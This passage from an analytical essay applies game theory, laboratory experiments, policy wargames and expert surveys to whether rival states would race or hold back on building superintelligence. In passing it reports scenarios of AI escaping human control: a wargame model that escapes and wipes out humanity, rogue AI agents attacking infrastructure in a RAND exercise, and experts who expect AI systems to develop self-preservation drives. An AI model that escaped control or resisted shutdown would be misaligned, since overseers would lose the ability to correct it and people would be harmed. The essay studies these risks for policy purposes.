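Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two governments that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows how serious the drawbacks of arming are for itself, but not for the other. These drawbacks may be financial, political or moral. Most governments would prefer that neither arm, though all would rather arm than be the only one without the new weapons. A few, the committed builders, see so few drawbacks that they will arm whatever they expect the other to do.

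Suppose a government loses 10 if only its rival arms, and gains 0.4 minus the cost of arming if it arms alone. Costs are spread evenly across governments from 0 to 8. The 5% of governments with costs below 0.4 are committed builders.

A government with a slightly higher cost would like mutual restraint, but it has a 5% chance of facing a committed builder. The expected benefit of arming is therefore 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10, or 0.88, so every government with a cost below 0.88 arms, which is 11% of them. The chance of facing an armed rival thus rises from 5% to 11%, which makes arming attractive to more governments. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%. Both governments arm for certain, although each was 95% sure that the other was not a committed builder.

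Whether doubt spreads this far depends on how many governments are nearly willing to arm. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" holds if, for every possible cost of arming, the share of governments with that cost or less is at least as large as the cost divided by the loss from being the only one unarmed. When it holds, everyone arms, however rare the committed builders are. Evenly spread costs always meet the condition. But if the 95% of governments that are not committed builders all have costs between 4 and 8, none has a cost below 0.88, so the process stops at the first step and restraint can survive.

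Beliefs about control could play the same role as the cost of arming, since a state that expects to keep control finds building cheap. But Baliga and Sjöström assume that every government would arm against an armed rival, whereas a state sufficiently afraid of losing control would not. The small model shows how much this matters. Let each fearful state have a private estimate of p, which it applies to both projects:

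- If estimates range evenly from 0 to 25%, then 36% of states are committed builders, and all the others end up building too.
- If estimates range evenly from 0 to 50%, then 18% are committed builders, and the process stops when 26% of states build.

In the second case, 41% of states would hold back even against a rival that was certain to build, and everyone knows that such states are common. This result depends on a second project adding to the danger. If two projects share a single risk, every state ends up building, even with the wider range of estimates.

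### Why private fear is not enough

Baliga and Sjöström trace their argument to a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. A man takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man will, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot.

Two governments could get into the same position. Suppose that both have privately raised their estimate of p from 5% to 20%, and each would now hold back if it were at least 35% sure that the other would. A's spies learn that B has changed its mind. B does not know this and still thinks A is committed to building, so B builds. A can predict this, so it builds as well, even though both governments fear losing control and A knows that they both do.

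These states lack common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's view, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation would require ways to establish common knowledge and to verify commitments. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's (2025) survey of research on mistrust, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, similarly distinguishes public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, from private ones, which can trap states in conflict.

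Governments can hold back without perfect common knowledge. Suppose each of the two thinks there is a 60% chance that the other has also raised its estimate to 20%, and both know they see each other this way. Both can then hold back, because 60% is more than the 35% they need.

It may also be enough for one government's views to become public. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt cannot spread if everyone knows one side's preferences. In the example with costs from 0 to 8, suppose everyone knows that B's cost is above 0.88. B can hold back because A has only a 5% chance of being a committed builder. Unless A is a committed builder, it can hold back too, because it expects B to. A government that published convincing evidence of its fear could therefore calm a race without learning exactly what its rival believed. The evidence would have to show that the government wanted mutual restraint,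 without showing that it was too frightened to respond if the rival built.

### When talk helps

Every government wants its rival to hold back, so even one committed to building superintelligence has reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find an arrangement in which talk can still prevent a race, but they prove that the simplest honest one, in which governments inclined to arm say so and the others promise peace, does not.

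Before choosing whether to arm, each government sends either a conciliatory or an aggressive message. Governments with high costs of arming send a conciliatory message and mean it. Those with very low costs, including all the committed builders, send the same message and then arm. Governments with costs in between send an aggressive message. If both messages are aggressive, neither government arms, because each has shown that it is not a committed builder. If the messages differ, both arm.

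The governments in between accept this because they care most about matching their rival, and sending an aggressive message lets them know what the rival will do. Their honesty also helps the others, because the governments that still sound conciliatory are then those that either strongly want to arm or hardly want to at all. The gap between these two groups stops doubt from spreading.

In the example with 5% committed builders, solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations gives these results:

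- Both governments hold back 44% of the time, compared with never if they cannot talk.
- Both arm 32% of the time.
- One arms against a rival that trusted it 24% of the time.

The chance of a race provably approaches zero as committed builders become rarer, but in this example it falls slowly. Both governments hold back 73% of the time if one government in 200 is a committed builder, and 90% of the time if one in 2,000 is.

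Baliga and Sjöström offer historical parallels for these strategies. Hitler sounded conciliatory in 1935, when he accepted a treaty he did not intend to keep, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it. The cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, since statesmen have many reasons to sound peaceful or hostile.

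This kind of talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma. If two states each trusted their own engineers but not the other's, they could discuss their fears sincerely and both would still want to build.

### Gestures that cost something

A state can also show its intentions by making a sacrifice that a deceiver would be unwilling to make. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that such gestures can build trust if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. By trustworthy, Kydd means that a state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

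Suppose that, in the small model, both states will build unless one makes a gesture that convinces its rival to hold back. A state that puts p at 20% would gain 4.56 more from mutual restraint than from a race. A state that puts p at 5% would gain 2.78 by using the gesture to deceive its rival and building alone. If making the gesture lowers a state's payoff by between 2.78 and 4.56, only the state that wants restraint will make it.

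But a state that considers its rival reckless has a strong motive to trick it into stopping. If it gives its own project a 5% risk and its rival's 30%, it expects −4.35 from a race and 0.45 from building alone, so it would give up as much as 4.80 to deceive its rival. The trustworthy state would give up less than that for peace, so a deceiver would match any sacrifice the trustworthy state was willing to make. A gesture that made it harder for the state to build, such as dismantling the necessary chips, would be more convincing because it would take away what a deceiver hopes to gain.

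Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's theory in laboratory games and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

### What rivals should learn about each other

More openness is not always safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a model to compare races in which states know both sides' capabilities, only their own, or neither.

When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, while states that are close cut corners to win. When each knows only its own capability, weak states take large risks because they expect to be behind. Making capabilities public is safer overall unless a small lead is nearly enough to win the race. The race is always at least as safe when states know neither side's capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead is reluctant to take risks.

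In the extreme case, where the more advanced project always wins and capabilities are public, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the states' enmity, capped at 100%. Enmity is the share of the prize that a state loses if its rival wins safely. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.09 gives a 10% chance.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, compared with its own 40. The United States still built over 1,000 by 1965, so mistaken estimates explain only part of the build-up.

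In this model, states are unsure how capable a rival is, not whether it thinks it can keep control. They also cannot stay out of the race, and a disaster is never worse for them than losing everything to a rival. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether states would accept a ban. They suggest that, late in a race, inspectors should report whether a project exists without telling each side exactly how close the other is.

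States have reasons to limit what inspectors see. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. If no arrangement meets both conditions, states may prefer to pay for an arms race. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control is easiest when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it is not already widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

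Katzke and Futerman think AI in general fails both tests but a superintelligence project could pass them. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other national means of surveillance could find, and states could keep their military AI systems elsewhere, out of inspectors' sight. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips would provide further checks. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many scattered sites or with much less computing power. A ban that relied on finding large data centres would then need far more intrusive inspections.

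### How good inspections must be

The small model supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections can work even if they are far from perfect, as long as inspectors find a secret project early enough for the other state to start its own and race on equal terms. The table shows how sure a fearful state must be of its rival's restraint before it holds back too.

| Chance of finding a secret project in time | p = 0 | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
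|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never holds back | Never holds back | 94% | 35% |
| 25% | Never holds back | 86% | 57% | 19% |
| 50% | 83% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

In the first two columns, the states start in a prisoner's dilemma, and in the other two they start in an assurance game. Early detection can matter more than which game they start in. With a 25% chance of detection, a state that puts p at 5% needs less trust than one that puts it at 10% and has no inspections.

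Early detection works so well because these states have little to gain from building alone and much to lose from a race. At p = 5%, a state no longer wants to cheat on a rival that complies once the chance of early detection exceeds about 16%. For states that each think the other reckless, the threshold is only about 9%, because they fear a race even more.

A serious objection is that no inspector can observe whether a government thinks control is possible. A ban could partly answer this by being strict enough to deter even a rival that believed its control methods were perfect. At p = 0, a fearful state still gives up cheating if the chance of early detection is above 40%. The parties might accept more inspection than they need, but they would not have to agree about p.

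But the states would need to know that each of them preferred a ban to a race. An ambitious state with V = 5 and D = 1 that puts p at 5% values a race at 0.83 and a ban at 0, so the risk of being caught would not deter it from cheating. Each state must also be willing to respond to cheating by starting its own project. A state that puts p above 29.4% will not do so, and a confident rival that knows this can cheat openly unless it faces some other punishment.

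Beliefs can also change after states sign a ban. Suppose both states put p at 20% and agree on inspections with a 25% chance of finding a secret project in time. Each needs to be only 19% sure that the other will comply. Then one state's engineers discover a better method of control, and its estimate of p falls to 5%. It now needs to be 86% sure, and it has good reason to keep the discovery secret. Progress in making superintelligence safer could therefore undermine a ban that depended on fear, unless the inspections were already strict enough for more confident states.

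## Laboratory games and policy exercises about shared catastrophe

The models so far predict what a rational state would do. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the payoffs and watch how people behave, so they know which game the players are in. In most of the relevant experiments, which come from research on climate change, a group has to pay to prevent a disaster that would hit everyone.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

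In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues gave €40 to each student in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had paid. If a group's payments reached €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If not, they faced a stated chance of losing it all, which was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the last ten.

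An equal share of the target is €20. The table shows how much a student could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

If students could pay only €20 or nothing, the 90% version would be an assurance game. A student would do best to pay if all five partners paid, but would waste the money if none of them did. Half the groups still missed the target. One likely reason is that students could also pay a little less than their share and hope someone else would make up the difference.

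Two states deciding whether to build superintelligence can't share out restraint in this way, because if one builds it, the other can't compensate by restraining itself more. This leaves them no shares to bargain over, but a single defector is enough to cause the disaster.

The failure of all ten groups at 10% risk is weak evidence that governments would ignore a 10% chance of losing control. Each student would have had to pay €20 to avoid an expected loss of €4, so keeping the money was best for the whole group. In the small model, however, a 10% chance is already enough to make building alone not worth the risk for the fearful states, because they have much more to lose than to gain.

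### A known danger line and an unknown one

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a similar experiment in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, in which the players could talk first and the danger began at a definite threshold. They put 400 German students in groups of ten and gave each student €31, of which the student could spend up to €11 on poker chips. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group.

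Without a catastrophe, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and earns the group €0.50 in total, of which the buyer gets only €0.05. Barrett and Dannenberg then added a catastrophe in which every member lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips. In one version, everybody knew that the group needed 150 chips. In another, a computerised spinning wheel chose the number after the students had bought their chips, with every number from 100 to 200 equally likely.

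Their rules give these expected payoffs in euros if each student buys either nothing or a full share. A full share is 15 chips when the line is known and 20 when it is unknown, because the group then needs 200 chips to be completely safe.

| Outcome for one student | Line known to be 150 | Line between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing while the others buy (T) | 22.75 | 37.00 |
| Everyone buys (R) | 32.50 | 30.00 |
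| Nobody buys (P) | 16.00 | 16.00 |
| Buys while the others do not (S) | 10.75 | 6.00 |
| Game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

When the threshold for catastrophe is known, a student who buys no chips reduces the group's total from 150 to 135 and makes the catastrophe certain. When the threshold is unknown, the same choice reduces the total from 200 to 180. The student saves €11 on chips but takes on a 20% chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €3. The catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, but when the threshold is unknown, one student's contribution reduces the chance of catastrophe too little to be worth the money.

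In two of Barrett and Dannenberg's four treatments, students knew only that the loss from the catastrophe would be between €10 and €20.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| How bad the loss would be | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Where the line was | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

In the last two treatments, four groups bought enough chips to have some chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each still faced at least an 80% chance of it, and catastrophe occurred in all four.

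Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge to buy a number of chips. When the line was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was unknown, students proposed higher targets, but 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, or 75% if the size of the loss was also uncertain. This fits the earlier argument that talk helps when the parties want to match each other and does little in a prisoner's dilemma. Two groups failed even with a known line, each because a single student bought far fewer chips than promised.

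Uncertainty about the size of the loss was harmless partly because of the range Barrett and Dannenberg chose. By their formulas, when the line is known, players face an assurance game if the loss is at least €5.25, and the smallest possible loss was nearly double that. A range from €0 to €6 would have averaged €3, too little to make anyone pay. The students also all had the same information about the loss, whereas two governments may disagree about how bad losing control would be.

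### How precisely rivals must know the line

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty about the line a group could tolerate. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer. If the line could be anywhere in a range of w chips, it also lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w. The chip is therefore worth buying, when the others have bought their share, if

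15/w ≥ 0.95,

which means that w can be at most 15.8. They tested ranges on both sides of this limit, with ten groups for each.

| Where the line could be | Width of the range | Groups that made themselves completely safe |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

In the second row, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping the catastrophe. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered it. The results for the exact line and the widest range match the 2012 results, so they may come from the same groups and shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.

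The small model leaves this problem out because it treats superintelligence as one thing that a state either builds or does not. Developers actually advance in steps, and nobody knows which step would produce a system that escapes control. Suppose each step brings a benefit of 1 to the state that takes it, and losing control harms each of two states by 10. If both know which step is fatal, neither will take it. But if each of the next 15 steps is equally likely to be the fatal one, the first has a 1 in 15 chance of being fatal, an expected harm of 0.67 to each state. The leading state gains by taking it, even though the expected harm to both states together is 1.33, more than the benefit.

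The risk of the next step rises as the leader survives earlier ones, because fewer candidates for the fatal step remain. After five safe steps, the next has a 1 in 10 chance of being fatal and is no longer worth taking. By then the leader has run a one-in-three risk of ruining both states, though together they would have done better to take no steps. Two governments could therefore agree that superintelligence would be ruinous and still be in something like a prisoner's dilemma over the next model.

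Researchers might narrow the range by finding warning signs. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, using a version of Milinski's game. A group that missed its target lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew the target was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it to either $84–156 or $108–132.

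Only the more precise warning helped, and Hurlstone and colleagues say it did not help reliably. Such a warning also comes after the players have settled into a pattern of behavior. If an AI incident revealed that control was beginning to fail, rivals would already be racing, and a lesson as vague as "somewhere in the next few generations of models" might leave the threshold too uncertain for them to cooperate.

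Negotiators can try to set a threshold of their own. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups also had to meet an intermediate target halfway through, which modestly raised their chance of meeting the final one. A treaty limit on the size of training runs could likewise give rivals a definite stopping point. But crossing a treaty limit does not bring on a catastrophe at once, as falling short of 150 chips did for the students, so the other parties would have to impose the penalty themselves.

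### How groups slip to the worse outcome

Even when everybody has the same favourite outcome and knows exactly how to reach it, a group can fail. The best-known demonstration is *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Their players each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, without talking, and what each earned depended on that choice and on the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen:

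earnings in dollars = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10, so 1 was the safe choice. Any number could be an equilibrium if everyone chose it.

In groups of 14 to 16, nearly a third of the players began with 7 and hardly anyone began with 1. But each group had at least one cautious member, and the others lowered their numbers once they saw the result. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing 1, although nobody had gained from the change. When Van Huyck and colleagues kept players in fixed pairs, most pairs settled on 7.

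The large groups behaved as Jervis fears stag hunters will, and most of the pairs behaved as Aggarwal and Dupont expect. A player in a large group has to trust everyone at once. In the Barrett and Dannenberg game with a known line, a student needs to be only 35% sure that all nine others will buy their shares. But if the nine decide independently, each has to be about 89% likely to buy for the chance that all of them do to reach 35%.

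If only the United States and China can build superintelligence, and each controls its own companies, the results for pairs are encouraging. If a dozen laboratories each decide for themselves, the results for large groups are a better guide. Communication might still help such a group avoid catastrophe, as it did for most of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten when they knew the threshold for catastrophe.

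None of these players could win dominance over the others. The most anyone could gain by defecting was a few euros, and the experimenters told everyone the odds. The experiments are good evidence that people will restrain themselves when they know that their own defection would ruin them. They are much weaker evidence of how people act when they are tempted by a large prize or distrust the person who tells them the odds.

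### A race with a prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play in pairs as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they were level.

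Each unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback, which would make a winner lose everything it had earned. A player who made the unsafe choice in every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and one who did so in half the rounds faced half that risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk also didn't predict who would play unsafely.

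The rules may explain much of this. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the maximum risk at 90%, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them is unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. The risk rises gradually with each unsafe choice, but whoever is ahead takes the whole prize. An occasional unsafe choice against a rival who stays safe therefore raises a player's expected score even at the highest risk, though the rival's response can deter it.

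The players did respond to each other. If a rival had just acted unsafely, the odds that a player would act unsafely next rose by 80 to 90%, at least when the two were level and the player had just acted safely. Players who had fallen behind also tended to act less safely, which would fit Roussel and colleagues' finding that the laggard can have the stronger reason to break a pause. But the evidence for this is thin, since the effect is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading either as proof of cause and effect.

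A more important limit is that a setback hurt only the company that had cut corners. The climate games have a catastrophe that everyone shares, but they lack this race's prize for coming first. A laboratory test of the superintelligence problem would need both the shared catastrophe and the prize, and experimenters would need to be able to vary the temptation to win alone.

### Exercises with officials and experts

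Policy exercises include both the prize and the shared catastrophe, often with players who have held government posts. In Intelligence Rising, four or more teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu. The teams decide how to spend limited resources while AI advances along the designers' technology tree.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the turn when human-level AI came within reach, no team spent anything on safety research. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told the teams that under these conditions a catastrophe was only a matter of time, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027,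 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity.

The players heard about the danger from someone who ran the game and knew its rules, a far more credible source than any government has. Fear of losing control still did not make them cooperate. This does not show whether they thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since distrustful teams will race in either game. To find out, a moderator could offer a team proof that its rivals had stopped and see whether it stopped too.

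Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years repeatedly saw teams reach international agreements, and also saw those agreements come under strain. This is more encouraging than the single game in Paris that ended in extinction, but it rests largely on what the facilitators noticed, and they had designed the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. As TIME points out, the rules assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, so the extinction in Paris is not evidence about the real chance of losing control. How the players responded to that danger is more informative, though people may take risks in an afternoon's game that they would never take in office.

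RAND has studied what officials might want to do after control has failed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers.

In the first half, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun taking over factories.

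The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, they thought the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw that they could not do both, because mobilising against China would wreck the cooperation they needed against the AI.

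Fear of an uncontrolled AI made people want to cooperate with a rival more clearly here than in any of the other exercises. But the players had nothing left to gain by building first, which removed a temptation that might have kept them from cooperating. Nobody played China, and a real Chinese government might have suspected that the story of a rogue AI was cover for an American attack, just as the Americans first suspected China. The players asked for better ways to trace an attack to its source. The rival would also have to believe the findings before it cooperated, so the two governments might need to agree in advance on how to investigate such an attack together.

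The four runs are part of a larger RAND programme. Girven counts 52 runs of nine AI crises, with more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND has since taken the method to Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing a crisis caused by AI. A crisis format is better suited to studying how governments respond to an accident than to studying the earlier decision to start or stop building, which a government would face over months or years while its rivals watched.

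Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a White House planning process for the arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room, where they tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves and simulated how a race between the two countries might unfold. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

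## What experts and the public believe about control

The people who run a laboratory game or policy exercise can tell the players how great the danger is, but governments have to estimate it themselves while hearing from researchers, advisers and voters who disagree. A government's answers to two questions would show which game it thinks it is in: whether it would build superintelligence if its rival held back (which compares T with R), and whether it would build it if its rival went ahead (which compares P with S). Survey researchers rarely ask either question. They usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, or whether AI is developing too fast.

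### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 the survey team contacted people who had published at any of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) replied. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the answers are now three years old.

In one question, respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. They also received one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

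| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run result is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

On the first question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. On the last, 51% did.

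Only the last question mentions control, and its median estimate is twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any means. It should be no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably explains the difference. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

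In the small model, going from 5% to 10% is enough to move the fearful states (V = 1, D = 4, L = 10) from a prisoner's dilemma to just inside the assurance game.

If we treat each answer to the control question as an estimate of p, the nearly half of researchers who gave less than 10% would put the fearful states in a prisoner's dilemma. The middle half of the answers spans 29 percentage points, so the top quarter must all be about 29% or higher, roughly where restraint becomes dominant. The remaining quarter or so would put those states in the assurance game. But if losing control were five times as bad, with L at 50, restraint would be dominant for everyone who answered 10% or more. AI researchers have no special knowledge of how much a government values victory or fears defeat.

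The answers are not quite estimates of p, either. They allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds such systems, and they leave out losses of control that fall short of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each of these tends to lower the answers relative to p. But the answers also cover every system that anyone might ever build, which tends to raise them because there are many more chances of failure than in a single project.

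These researchers have also been poor forecasters of AI's progress. As a group, they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, about three years later. Experts still disagreed widely in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040 at about 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Being wrong about the speed of progress doesn't make these researchers wrong about control, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk.

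Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports another survey, in which only 3% of researchers named an out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier or sooner.

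One of Grace and colleagues' questions bears more directly on whether people see a prisoner's dilemma. They asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming that any change "affects all projects equally", which removes the fear of falling behind. About 35% wanted slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Someone who wants everyone to go faster doesn't see a dilemma, at least over those five years. But the question did not mention superintelligence, and people who want faster progress now might still want to stop short of that.

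### Why experts disagree

Well-known individuals disagree even more. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a war or a deliberate attack with AI as well as a loss of control.

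For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, mostly academic researchers, with some engineers and safety specialists. Their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group sees AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

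Much of the disagreement is about p. Among all respondents, 35% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on that statement and academics 2.9. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many people who doubt that the danger is large therefore still think it deserves attention.

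Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research, and suggests explaining its basic concepts better. That might help, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety, which could explain part of the link. The sample is also small, only 10% of those contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

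A government's choice of experts can decide the answer it gets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a public event on existential risk at Harvard University, which adapted one of Grace and colleagues' questions. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, but a government's advisers are not chosen at random either.

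AI models' answers add to the agreement but provide little further evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers a survey question. The median estimate of existential risk from AI was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost all the models named loss of control as the most likely cause. The researchers warn that the estimates are not independent, because the models probably repeat published expert surveys in their training data.

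### Officials and their advisers

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, which makes it the survey closest to the people who make policy. A third expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. Separately, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10 million people.

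In the same survey, 61% of respondents said the probability of catastrophe was at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. Only 40% put that probability at 5% or higher, so if both questions were about the same kind of catastrophe, at least 21% of respondents must have had a threshold below 5%. In the small model, a solo threshold below 5% means that losing control would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good.

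Of all the questions in these surveys, this one comes closest to asking about the game, but it leaves out what China does. Respondents who imagined China stopping too were comparing R with T, while those who imagined it carrying on were comparing S with P. A preference for restraint in the second case is much stronger evidence against a race. Leadership in AI also covers far more than building superintelligence, and the catastrophe could come from an enemy's misuse of AI, which 72% ranked among their top three concerns. People worried mainly about such misuse might see American leadership as protection.

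The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, supported the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped conduct it. The survey closed before the security incidents of 2026 became public.

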